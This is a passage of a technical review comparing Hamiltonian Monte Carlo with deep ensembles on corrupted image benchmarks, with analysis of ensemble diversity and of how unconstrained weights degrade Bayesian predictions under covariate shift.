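Izmailov and colleagues report that HMC also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on clean CIFAR-100 images and on IMDB film reviews. On five small regression problems, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, it generally matched or beat the other methods. On the Boston data, its error was slightly higher than that of two approximate methods, but its log-likelihood was much better. They tested HMC under shift only on CIFAR-10-C and, with a small network, on MNIST digits with added random noise. Balabanov and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-100, with HMC 4.6 points ahead on clean images and 7.2 points behind on the corrupted images of CIFAR-100-C. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be specific to one data set, but both data sets consist of similar small photographs, and both tests used the same network design and the same kinds of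 artificial corruption.

The 20-layer network is small, and its normalization and activation functions were changed to suit the sampler. The follow-up paper found a similar pattern with an even smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Neither result is strong evidence about networks hundreds of times larger.

All the methods were trained on the same reduced set, which leaves out 18% of the standard 50,000 images, so the reduction does not directly favour any of them. It probably lowers all the scores somewhat. A larger training set might also change the gaps between methods, but we can't tell from the benchmark by how much.

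The single network is also not exactly the peak of the posterior that HMC sampled. Tuning gave it a weight decay of 10, which would correspond to a prior variance of 1/10, whereas HMC used 1/5. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from the network's stronger regularization.

The lack of data augmentation is probably the most important limitation for anyone choosing a method in practice. Practical ensembles nearly always use augmentation, and some evidence suggests that it helps ordinary training more than it helps sampling. In a side experiment, Izmailov and colleagues ran a small-batch sampler on the same type of network, sampling both the ordinary posterior and a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on weights that fit the training data better and so behaves more like ordinary training. Augmentation raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 85.5% for the ordinary posterior and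 from 80.8% to 89.6% for the cold one.

If ensembles gain as much from augmentation as the cold version did, HMC would fall behind on clean images as well as corrupted ones. The 2021 benchmark shows that HMC beats ensembles on clean images when neither can use augmentation, but this doesn't establish that it beats the ensembles people actually train, which use augmentation.

### These scores beside current ones

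Flips and crops alone do little for robustness. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) used them to train a wider, 28-layer network, which reached 94.61% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 71.55% on CIFAR-10-C. The second score is about the same as that of the single network of 2021, though the match is approximate because they averaged over 15 corruptions. Adding randomly chosen geometric and colour changes to the training images raised accuracy on corrupted images to 87.1%.

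Their best network scored 93.54% on corrupted images and 97.01% on clean ones. It also trained on a million computer-generated images and on images restyled to resemble various artworks. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, the best listed entries score 92.78% on CIFAR-10-C, and a network with standard training scores 73.46%. The gains over standard training are about 20 points, more than three times the gap between HMC and the deep ensemble.

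Large pretrained models score even higher on clean images. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (2025) reports 98.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of other images. Heavy corruption remains harder. In *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026), CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, mislabels 24.5% of the images at the highest corruption intensity. A method that adapts the model to the test images as they arrive cuts this to 13.0%. The networks in the 2021 benchmark had no pretraining and no access to the test images, so their scores are weak evidence of how well vision models now cope with corruption. The scores are still useful for comparing ways of choosing weights when everything else is nearly the same.

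## How much posterior samples and ensemble members disagree

A leading explanation for the robustness of deep ensembles is that their members disagree. When one network makes a confident mistake on a blurred photograph, others may predict something else, which makes the average more accurate or at least less confident. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured this disagreement and argued that it explained why ensembles had beaten other methods under shift. Izmailov and colleagues say their HMC chains are highly diverse too. The evidence that HMC samples disagree even more than ensemble members is indirect, but if they do, disagreement alone can't be what makes an average robust.

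### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure is pairwise disagreement, the fraction of test inputs on which two networks' most probable labels differ. For a larger set of networks, one averages this fraction over all pairs.

Inaccurate networks tend to disagree more, because an image has only one right label but many wrong ones. Fort and colleagues worked out how often two networks with accuracies a and b would disagree on a problem with C classes if their predictions were uncorrelated:

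a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The terms a(1 − b) and b(1 − a) cover inputs that only one network gets right, and the remaining term covers inputs that both get wrong with different predictions. With ten classes, two networks with 90% accuracy would disagree on 19% of inputs, and two with 80% accuracy would disagree on 36%. Fort and colleagues therefore divide the disagreement by the error rate, which turns these figures into 1.9 and 1.8. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) applies this correction and still finds that diversity falls as accuracy rises.

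Pairwise disagreement takes no account of confidence. A measure that does is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy. The entropy of a prediction p is H[p] = −Σ p(y) log p(y), which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even spread over the labels. For M networks with predictions p₁, …, p_M and average p̄, the diversity at one input is

H[p̄] − (1/M) × (H[p₁] + … + H[p_M])

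Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, and another network gives the reverse. Their average is 50/50, which has an entropy of 0.693, while each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.056. The diversity is the difference, 0.637. If both networks had answered 50/50, the average would be the same but the diversity would be zero. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that diversity also equals the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) from the members' predictions to their average.

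Such measures can reveal when an ensemble has many members but little variety. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports on four networks trained on MNIST with BatchEnsemble, an efficient method whose members share most of their weights. The four networks almost never disagreed, even on shifted or unfamiliar inputs, whereas members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially.

### Evidence that HMC samples are more diverse

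The main evidence from the 2021 study is that HMC's averaged predictions are less confident than the deep ensemble's on clean CIFAR-10 images. This alone doesn't show that HMC samples disagree more than ensemble members do. The entropy of an averaged prediction is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions plus the disagreement among them, so HMC's higher entropy could come from more disagreement or from less confident individual samples. The second explanation is plausible because HMC samples fit the training data less closely than trained networks do.

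Izmailov and colleagues plotted the probability that each of 100 samples from one chain gave to the true label for each of eight CIFAR-10 test images. The probability stayed close to 1 on some images but varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1 on others, with some samples in between. In the latter cases the samples contradict one another, since samples that were each unsure would have given middling probabilities. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior favours confident classifiers and that the training data do not counteract this. They did not make the same plot for ensemble members, whose probabilities might vary as much on the same images.

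The accuracy results also suggest that HMC samples disagree more than ensemble members. Single HMC samples tend to be less accurate than single trained networks, yet on clean images the HMC average is more accurate than the ensemble. Averaging must therefore correct more mistakes for HMC, and it can correct a mistake only where at least one network predicts a different label. Some of the extra disagreement would follow from the HMC samples' lower accuracy alone. The low R̂ values on predictions can't show whether HMC samples disagree more than ensemble members, because they compare HMC chains only with one another.

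A direct test would measure disagreement among HMC samples and among ensemble members, using the same network and images. No published study appears to have done this for full-batch HMC at the scale of the 2021 benchmark, even though the team released its samples.

The most closely related studies have conflicting results. Fort and colleagues mainly compared independently trained networks with networks sampled from the neighbourhood of one solution. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from the training data. Diversity was 0.384 for the independent networks and at most 0.155 for every kind of neighbourhood sampling. They also tested a small-batch sampler that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size to reach new solutions. Its networks were significantly less diverse than independently trained ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.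 But all the networks in each run shared one random start, and each cycle lasted only 50 passes over the data, so this result is weak evidence about HMC.

In heart-scan segmentation, *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2024) found slightly less diversity in a single chain of small-batch HMC than in a deep ensemble, but more in several chains together. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) used the 2021 HMC checkpoints to compare the diversity of HMC with that of two small-batch samplers, taking ten samples from each method, but did not include deep ensembles in the comparison.

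The clearest support comes from a toy problem in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023). The paper computes the entropy-based measure for two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in a plane. In some places far from the class boundary, HMC samples disagreed but the members of a deep ensemble did not. It is reasonable to expect the same on CIFAR-10, but nobody has measured it.

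### How closely the averages match

Agreement and total variation answer a different question, because they compare one averaged predictor with another. Agreement is the share of test images on which the two averages have the same most probable label. Total variation also takes account of the probabilities. For a single image, it is

½ × Σ |p̂(y) − p(y)|

where p̂ is HMC's average, p is the other method's, and the sum runs over all labels. The reported figure is the mean over all images. If HMC gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while an ensemble gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the two agree on the label but have a total variation of 0.3. Neither measure depends on the spread behind the averages. A single network that reproduced HMC's averaged probabilities exactly would match HMC perfectly on both, with no diversity at all.

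Izmailov and colleagues compared seven methods with HMC. These included the methods in the accuracy benchmark and three versions of SGHMC, a small-batch sampler that adds momentum to SGLD. One version raises and lowers the step size in cycles, and another also rescales the step for each weight (preconditioning). For the HMC row, they compared one chain with the average of the other two.

| Method | Agreement, clean (%) | Total variation, clean | Agreement, corrupted (%) | Total variation, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted (%) |
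|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 91.54 | 0.110 | 77.99 | 0.214 | 78.80 |
| SGHMC | 91.98 | 0.109 | 78.98 | 0.203 | 78.20 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.52 | 0.115 | 79.29 | 0.220 | 76.99 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 92.67 | 0.099 | 80.93 | 0.194 | 76.43 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.75 | 0.136 | 75.47 | 0.245 | 75.40 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 90.96 | 0.111 | 79.65 | 0.205 | 73.42 |
| Single SGD network | 85.48 | 0.190 | 72.01 | 0.334 | 71.04 |
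| HMC, between chains | 94.01 | 0.074 | 86.00 | 0.133 | 70.91 |

The ensemble and HMC predict different labels on 8.5% of clean images and 20.7% of corrupted ones. HMC chains disagree with each other on 6.0% and 14.0%, or about 70% as often. The HMC average therefore varies with the chains used, particularly on corrupted images, as Sharma and colleagues also found.

On clean images, the ensemble and HMC also make many of the same mistakes. The formula for uncorrelated predictions, applied to their accuracies, gives a disagreement rate of about 20.5%, more than twice the actual rate.

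The paper claims that the deep ensemble comes closer to HMC than SGLD and SGHMC do, citing total variation on clean images and agreement on corrupted ones. But in its table, the ensemble's total variation is 0.115, which is worse than SGLD's 0.110 and SGHMC's 0.109. The ensemble beats both samplers only in agreement on corrupted images. Its total variation is probably higher because it is more confident than HMC, which affects total variation even when the predicted labels match. By contrast, *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) found that ensembles came closer to HMC than SGLD and SGHMC did on small problems, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions.

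### Do methods closer to HMC lose robustness?

Izmailov and colleagues noticed that the two cyclical samplers matched HMC more closely than the simpler samplers did but were less accurate on corrupted images. They took this as a further sign that a more faithful approximation to the posterior can be less robust.

Among the four small-batch samplers, the relationship between closeness to HMC and accuracy on corrupted images depends on how one measures closeness. The rank correlation is −0.8 if closeness means agreement on corrupted images, −0.4 if it means total variation on those images, and +0.2 with either measure on clean images. The correlation is positive on clean images largely because the preconditioned sampler, the least robust of the four, is also the furthest from HMC on those images. With only four methods, none of these values is strong evidence. Adding the ensemble, variational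 inference and the single network makes all four correlations positive, so methods closer to HMC tend to be more robust in this larger group.

Part of the result also comes from measuring closeness on the corrupted images, which pushes the correlation between closeness and accuracy downwards. HMC labels only 70.9% of these images correctly. Each point of accuracy above that requires at least one point of disagreement with HMC, so a method that agreed with HMC on 90% of images could reach at most 80.9%. At the agreement levels in the table, the maximum possible accuracy is about 90% or higher, so this limit does not determine the scores. Measuring closeness on clean images has the opposite bias, because HMC is the most accurate method there and methods that agree with it tend to be accurate.

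Some evidence supports the suggestion. Corruption lowers the accuracy of the two cyclical samplers by 13 to 14 points, compared with about 11 for plain SGLD and SGHMC, so their weakness is not simply poor accuracy overall. The dropout ensemble that Balabanov and colleagues tuned to resemble HMC was about two points less accurate on corrupted images than their plain ensemble. However, when Izmailov and colleagues looked at each corruption separately, SGLD and the preconditioned sampler behaved more like deep ensembles than like HMC. The comparison across methods is too weak to establish a general rule, because the methods also differ in step size, noise and number of samples. A better test would vary only how faithfully a method samples the posterior.

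### Detecting unfamiliar images

HMC detected unfamiliar images slightly better than the ensemble, but this doesn't show that its samples disagree more. Izmailov and colleagues scored each image by the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, so networks that were all equally unsure would do just as well as networks that disagreed. Specialized detectors also did far better than both methods on the house numbers of SVHN, with areas under the ROC curve (AUCs) of 0.967 and 0.991, against 0.881 for HMC.

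*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) confirms that ensemble members disagree more on data from a different source than on ordinary test data. But this difference disappears among inputs on which single networks are equally uncertain on average, so one network's uncertainty already provides much of the information in ensemble disagreement.

Schweighofer and colleagues found a small benefit from disagreement in networks trained on MNIST digits. They scored each input by how much other networks' predictions differed from those of one chosen network. On handwritten letters, this score had an AUC of 0.924 when the other networks came from a deep ensemble and 0.869 when they came from a cyclical small-batch sampler. The chosen network's own entropy gave an AUC of 0.888, making it a better warning signal than the sampler's disagreement. Whether full-batch HMC samples would do better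 is unknown.

### Why wider coverage is useful

The case for diversity is that several explanations usually fit the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of an epidemic whose early case counts fit a range of infection rates. The choice of rate matters little if they all lead to similar forecasts for a given date, but if the forecasts differ widely, nobody should trust a single one, however well it fits the early counts. Similarly, a set of networks that covers the functions consistent with the training data can reveal when an answer depends on which function one picks.

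A deep ensemble may miss some of the functions that fit the training data because all its members learn in the same way. Gradient descent starts with the input features that best predict the label, so networks with different random starts can end up relying on the same features. For example, if every ship in the training set is on blue water, both colour and shape identify ships. If every network learns colour, all of them might confidently classify a car on a blue background as a ship. Weight decay also makes the members more alike by pulling every weight that the data do not constrain towards zero. The members then agree because of how they were trained, even though the data do not support their shared prediction.

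Schweighofer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small classification task. For one test point, some networks that fitted the training data well predicted a class that no member of the deep ensemble predicted. To find such networks, their method searches, for each test input, for weights that fit the training data about as well as a reference network's but predict a different class. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ordinary classifiers confidently mislabel them, the method reached an AUC of 0.753, against 0.709 for an ensemble of networks of different sizes.

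Engineers who use neural networks in place of slow simulations face the same limitation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that random starts and data shuffling do not always keep members diverse. Diversity also does not guarantee that the members represent the posterior. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) points out that ordinary training lacks the added noise that makes Langevin methods sample from the right distribution.

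More spread is not always better. Jordahn and colleagues surrounded each ensemble member with an approximate local posterior, then shrank these distributions by factors of up to 1,000. In almost every CIFAR test, shrinking them improved the log-likelihood on ordinary test images. Their approximations were crude, so the exact posterior might behave differently.

Wide coverage can also reduce accuracy on corrupted images, which still have a correct label. Many functions fit every clean training photograph but make absurd predictions when a little noise is added. A posterior average includes these functions in whatever proportion the prior allows, because the clean photographs provide no evidence against them. An ensemble that leaves them out may understate the uncertainty that the data leave but still predict the correct label more often.

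## Why weights the data leave free spoil predictions on shifted inputs

In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so the weights attached to them don't affect how well a network fits the training digits. Izmailov and colleagues use such weights to explain why HMC does poorly under covariate shift. In posterior samples these weights take random values from the prior, while ordinary training shrinks them to zero. The random weights don't affect predictions on clean digits, but they do when noise brightens the corner pixels. The argument extends to any linear relation among the inputs that holds throughout the training set.

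### A pixel that is always black

Take a fully connected network and an image with pixels x₁, …, x_m. A hidden unit in the first layer computes

h = φ(w₁x₁ + … + w_m x_m + b)

where b is a bias and φ is an activation function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let u be the weight from a black corner pixel to this unit, and let r stand for all the other weights and biases in the network. On every training image the corner pixel contributes u × 0 = 0. The network's outputs on the training set therefore depend only on r, and so does the likelihood:

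p(D | u, r) = p(D | r)

Suppose the prior treats u as independent of the other weights, so that it splits into p(u) p(r). Bayes' rule then gives

p(u, r | D) = [p(D | r) p(r) / p(D)] × p(u) = p(r | D) p(u)

By Lemma 1 of *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, the posterior of u is exactly its prior, however many images the training set contains. The posterior therefore shows none of the narrowing that data normally cause, which statisticians call posterior contraction.

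The MAP solution maximises the same product. Since u appears only in p(u), the maximum puts u at the peak of the prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian. In a posterior draw, u typically has a size of about 0.1 when the prior variance is 1/100, as in the MNIST experiments.

The lemma holds for any activation function and any layers above, because a weight multiplied by zero has no effect on anything downstream. It does require u to be independent of the other weights under the prior. Otherwise, the data can shift u indirectly by shifting the weights it is linked to. Even then, once r is fixed, the data have no further effect on the distribution of u.

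### Any linear dependence among the inputs

Few data sets have inputs that are exactly zero in every example. Even MNIST's black corner pixels take a constant negative value if preprocessing subtracts the same average brightness from every pixel. Proposition 2 covers this case and many others because it requires only that some fixed combination of the inputs has the same value on every training image.

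Suppose two pixels are always equal in the training data. Their joint contribution to a hidden unit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so the data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Under independent Gaussian priors with variance α², the difference w₁ − w₂ therefore keeps its prior distribution, N(0, 2α²), in the posterior. The MAP solution makes the two weights equal. If noise in a test image raises one pixel by δ and lowers the other by δ, the unit's input changes by δ(w₁ − w₂). This change is zero for the MAP solution but has a standard deviation of √2 αδ across posterior draws.

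The general proof rotates the inputs until the dependence looks like a black pixel. Write the first-layer weights as a matrix W, with one column for each hidden unit, and add a constant input of 1 to stand for the bias. Let c be a vector of length one with x·c = 0 for every training input x. Choose an orthogonal matrix V, meaning a rotation or reflection, whose first column is c. Since VVᵀ is the identity,

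xW = (xV)(VᵀW)

The network is unchanged, but its inputs are now xV and its weights are VᵀW. The first new input, x·c, is zero on all the training data. Rotation does not change a Gaussian prior that gives every weight the same variance, so the new weights are still independent with variance α², and Lemma 1 applies to the weights that multiply x·c. These weights form a free direction, meaning that changing them does not affect the network's outputs on the training inputs.

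The proof relies on the prior being Gaussian. A Laplace prior, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, changes shape under rotation. For two equal pixels, it penalises every split of a positive sum w₁ + w₂ into two positive weights by the same amount, so the MAP solution need not make the weights equal. The data still leave the difference w₁ − w₂ free, but neither half of the Gaussian result holds exactly.

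The proposition's informal claim that MAP ignores a broken dependence is also slightly wrong when the constant isn't zero. If a pixel always has the value k, the data constrain only kw + b, where w is the pixel's weight and b is the bias. Weight decay favors the smallest w and b that give the required sum, and these satisfy w = kb. The weight is therefore small but not zero, and the MAP prediction changes slightly when the pixel does. MAP ignores the pixel completely if k is zero or if the penalty leaves out the bias.

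Photographs contain many combinations of pixels that are almost constant and few that are exactly so, and the propositions cover only the exact case. Linear regression suggests how the effect fades. If a direction has variance s² in n training inputs and the labels have noise variance σ², the posterior variance along it is

1 / (1/α² + ns²/σ²)

With n = 50,000, α² = 1/100 and σ² = 1, a direction with s = 0.01 keeps about 95% of its prior variance, while one with s = 1 keeps 0.2%. More data will eventually constrain the first direction, but never a direction where s stays at 0. Very small training sets always leave some directions with s = 0. For example, 50 MNIST images can constrain at most 50 of the 785 independent directions in the weights and bias that feed a hidden unit, so at least 735 stay free.

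### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. A weight that multiplies a black corner pixel at one position multiplies part of a pen stroke at another, so dead pixels alone leave no weight free. Izmailov and colleagues therefore treat the layer as a fully connected one applied to every patch of the image. Proposition 3 requires the dependence to hold across all patches in the training set, including those that overlap the padding around the edge. Under that condition, the earlier proof applies unchanged.

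This condition is stricter because a filter is applied to hundreds of patches in each image. Grey photographs stored in three colour channels are a simple example that meets it. Red, green and blue are equal in every patch, so the training data don't constrain how the filter responds to differences between the channels. A slight colour tint at test time would then make the random values of these unconstrained weights affect the predictions.

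The theory also predicts which corruptions should be harmful. Moving a digit sideways should hardly affect a convolutional network, because it produces nearly the same set of small patches. The theory gives less reason to expect robustness from a fully connected network, because the move can brighten pixels that were always black in training. Independent noise on every pixel should be harmful because it adds variation in all directions, including those that were constant in training.

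### How random weights reach the prediction

Posterior weights that equal the prior are harmless if averaging cancels their effects. Proposition 1 says when it doesn't. Let the dead pixel take the value c at test time and let c grow. ReLU is positively homogeneous: multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The factor c therefore passes through every layer, and the network's final scores (before they become probabilities) have the form

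c × A(w) + a remainder that stays bounded

where A(w) is the output the network would give if the dead pixel were its only input and it had no biases after the first layer's inputs. If A(w) has a nonzero mean over the posterior, the mean score grows in proportion to c. In a classifier, once c is large enough, each draw predicts whichever class has the largest entry in A(w). The rest of the image no longer affects the answer.

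The proof assumes that the prior on the other weights has bounded support, but a Gaussian has unbounded support. This gap looks easy to close for the mean score, because the remainder is at most a polynomial in the sizes of the weights, and so has a finite mean under a Gaussian. A classifier's likelihood never exceeds one, so the posterior density is at most the prior density divided by p(D), and the mean is also finite under the posterior. Positive homogeneity is a more important restriction. The residual network in the 2021 benchmark used Swish, which resembles ReLU only for large inputs, so the lemma applies to the network's first layer but this proposition does not strictly apply.

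Real pixels have limited brightness, so a single one can't dominate an image, but many free directions together can. Suppose a hidden unit has 100 free directions, the prior standard deviation is 0.1, and the noise along each direction has a standard deviation of 3. The noise then adds a random term to the unit's input with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3. If all the unit's weights came from the prior, a clean image of 784 standardised pixels would contribute about 2.8, so the noise is as large as the signal.

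### A worked example

A network with one hidden unit is enough to make the average choose the wrong class. Let

h = ReLU(x₁ + w x₂), logit = 4h − 2

and let the probability of class 1 be 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). Assume that training has fixed everything except w, that x₂ was always zero, and that w has prior N(0, 1). On training inputs the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.12 at x₁ = 0 and 0.88 at x₁ = 1, whatever the value of w.

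Now set x₂ = c. The MAP solution has w = 0, so its two probabilities stay at 0.12 and 0.88. For the posterior average at x₁ = 0, half of all draws have a negative w, which ReLU cuts off, and they still give 0.12. The other half have a logit of 4cw − 2. The average is

½ × 0.119 + ∫₀^∞ N(w; 0, 1) / (1 + e^(2 − 4cw)) dw

Numerical integration gives these values:

| x₂ = c | Average at x₁ = 0 | Average at x₁ = 1 |
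|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| limit as c grows | 0.56 | 0.56 |

At x₁ = 0, the predicted class flips when c passes about 3.5. As c grows without bound, the predictions for the two inputs become the same, so the averaged prediction no longer depends on x₁, the only feature that mattered in training.

At c = 10, about 52% of the draws predict the right class at x₁ = 0. The average over all draws is wrong because most of the other 48% are almost certain of class 1, while the correct draws still give class 1 a probability of 0.12. The flip therefore depends on ReLU treating positive and negative values of w differently.

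### Models that are linear in their weights

Without the ReLU, the prediction becomes less confident as c grows, but the predicted class can't change. If the logit is 4(x₁ + w x₂) − 2, its distribution at x₁ = 0 is symmetric around −2 for every c, so the average probability of class 1 stays below 0.5. It rises to 0.40 at c = 2 and 0.48 at c = 10.

The result is stronger in Bayesian linear regression. The posterior is Gaussian, so its mean and its peak coincide, and a linear model's average prediction equals its prediction at the average weights. Izmailov and colleagues therefore conclude that posterior averaging and MAP are equally accurate under any covariate shift, and they say the same of Gaussian process regression. If a test input has a component v outside the training subspace, the free weights add a random term with mean zero and variance α²‖v‖² to the prediction, which increases the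 uncertainty but doesn't change the average prediction.

Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), works through the smallest case, a line f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂ fitted to the single point x = 1/3, y = 1. All parameters with θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 3 fit perfectly, and along this free direction the posterior has the same standard deviation as the prior, α. If the label noise is small, the mean prediction is 0.3x + 0.9, which is also the MAP prediction. The free direction adds a standard deviation of α|3x − 1|/√10 to the prediction, which is zero at the data point and about 2.5α at x = 3. According to the thesis, the posterior matches the prior in this way only if the prior covariance does not mix free and constrained directions, as when all weights have the same variance.

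People usually want this behaviour from a Bayesian model, and some methods are designed to produce it. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) replaces a trained network with a linear approximation and spreads the posterior only along directions that leave predictions on the training data unchanged. The thesis reports excellent detection of unfamiliar inputs with this kind of posterior. Randomness along free directions can therefore help flag unfamiliar inputs, but it causes wrong predictions when it passes through a nonlinear network before averaging.

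### Why ensembles escape

A deep ensemble averages networks that are each close to a MAP solution. Only weight decay acts on a free weight during training, so after t steps of size η, one that started at u₀ has the value

u_t = (1 − η/α²)ᵗ u₀

If η/α² is 0.001, ten thousand steps shrink a weight that the data leave free by a factor of about 20,000. Each ensemble member ends with that weight near zero, so their average ignores the broken dependence, as each member does. The members can still differ in directions that the data constrain, or where the loss has several separate minima.

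Without weight decay, a weight the data leave free stays at its random starting value, which is usually small. For a layer with 784 inputs, the common He initialisation uses a standard deviation of √(2/784), or about 0.05, which is half the prior's standard deviation of 0.1 in the MNIST experiments. An ensemble trained without weight decay should therefore suffer a milder form of the same problem. Izmailov and colleagues found that single networks trained without decay remained competitive under shift, and that smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most MNIST corruptions.

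The optimiser thus favours some weights over others that have the same likelihood. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) requires every network in its distribution to fit the training data perfectly, and deliberately uses the optimiser's bias instead of an explicit prior to choose among them.

Averaging several trained networks gives no protection by itself, as anchored ensembles show. They pull each member towards its own random draw a from the prior, with the penalty ‖w − a‖²/(2α²). Along a direction the data leave free, the member ends up at a, so the ensemble reproduces the prior there just as HMC does and should have the same weakness on corrupted images. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) proposes anchoring because ordinary weight decay makes the members too similar where there are no data. For regression in such regions,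 the extra spread from anchoring is an advantage. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) shows that a suitable choice of anchors recovers the exact posterior when prior and likelihood are Gaussian in the weights.

Izmailov and colleagues also suggest a second reason for MAP's robustness. Stochastic gradient descent tends to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely affect it, and the shift in the loss surface caused by corruption may do less damage there. Flatness can't explain what happens along free directions, because the training loss is perfectly flat along them for both HMC samples and MAP solutions.

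Some other approximations also avoid this problem. Izmailov and colleagues list dropout and SWAG, which both stay close to a trained solution. Whether variational inference is affected depends on the form of its distribution.

### Free directions deeper in the network

A hidden unit that outputs zero on every training image acts like a dead pixel, because its outgoing weights have no effect on the likelihood. The MAP solution shrinks these weights to zero, whereas a posterior sample draws them from the prior. If a corrupted image activates the unit, the sampled weights send random signals into the next layer. This version of the lemma holds only for fixed weights in the earlier layers, because the same unit may be active in another posterior draw. Izmailov and colleagues expect such units to be common in very deep or overparametrized networks, but they do not measure how much of the posterior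 contains them.

Larger networks also have free directions that are harmless. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, corrupted or clean. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) analyze both harmless and harmful directions. They approximate the posterior by a Gaussian around one solution and find that the Gaussian's variance equals the prior's along every direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order. This extends the result from the first layer to the whole network, but only near that solution.

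A weight whose distribution resembles the prior can still be constrained by the data in combination with other weights. Kobialka and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes (a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M)x. The data fix the sum in brackets, yet the distribution of each weight gets closer to the prior as M grows. In their sampled networks, weights remained substantially correlated even where their individual distributions were close to the prior. The ResNet weights whose standard deviations matched the prior in the 2021 experiments may therefore still be tightly constrained in combination.

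Kobialka and colleagues also looked for groups of hidden units with redundant outputs on the training data. In large networks with one hidden layer, nearly every posterior sample contained such groups. Exchanging weight between two units is harmless if their outputs are proportional on all inputs. But if they are proportional only on the training inputs, noise in a new input can break that proportionality, and the random split of weight between them then affects the prediction. They did not test shifted inputs, so it is unknown how much of the redundancy is harmful.

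Nor does the dependence have to be linear. Izmailov and colleagues consider a network that multiplies powers of positive inputs:

f(x) = x₁^(w₁) × … × x_m^(w_m)

Suppose it has two inputs, the width and height of rectangles, and every training rectangle has area 1. Rotating the weights as before gives a new input c = (x₁x₂)^(1/√2), which was always 1, and a weight v attached to it. Since 1ᵛ = 1, v is free and keeps its prior N(0, α²). On a rectangle of a different area, the average prediction gains the factor

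E[cᵛ] = exp(α²(ln c)²/2)

With α = 1, this factor is 1.27 at c = 2 and 14.2 at c = 10. MAP sets v to zero, which keeps the factor at 1. Linear dependencies matter for ordinary networks because their layers first compute weighted sums of their inputs. A network that multiplies its inputs is vulnerable to dependencies among the products.

### In what sense Bayesian averaging is optimal

Bayesian averaging's optimality guarantee seems to conflict with its poor predictions on shifted inputs. The abstract of an invited talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, describes the common view that Bayesian predictions should be more reasonable under covariate shift, and the speaker's surprise at finding the opposite.

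The guarantee itself is simple. Fix the training data D and a test input x, and let q(y) be any prediction. If the world follows the model, the label has distribution p(y | x, D), and the expected log-likelihood of q is

Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y)

This is largest when q equals p(y | x, D), the posterior average. The argument applies to each x separately, so it still holds under covariate shift, provided the choice of x gives no information about the true weights. It also assumes that the true weights are a draw from the prior.

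The worked example shows how much that assumption matters. The table gives the expected negative log-likelihood (lower is better) at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10.

| True value of w | Posterior average | MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from N(0, 1) | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Zero | 0.75 | 0.37 |

If x₂ has a random effect, MAP is badly overconfident and the average is the best possible prediction, but if x₂ has no effect, MAP is better. Corruption benchmarks are examples of the second case, because their designers chose changes that don't affect the correct label.

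A Gaussian prior gives almost no probability to all the free weights being close to zero. For a hidden unit with 100 free directions, the chance that a draw makes all 100 weights smaller in magnitude than a tenth of their standard deviation is about 10⁻¹¹⁰. Clean training images can't raise this probability, because they don't constrain these weights.

Izmailov and colleagues distinguish this failure from the familiar one, in which the model contains no good solution and the posterior contracts onto a bad one. *Machine Learning* (2025) calls the case where the true process lies outside the model "M-open". In the failure discussed here, the model does contain a robust solution, such as the MAP network. The difference is small in practice, because averaging gives that solution and its close neighbours a negligible share of the prediction.

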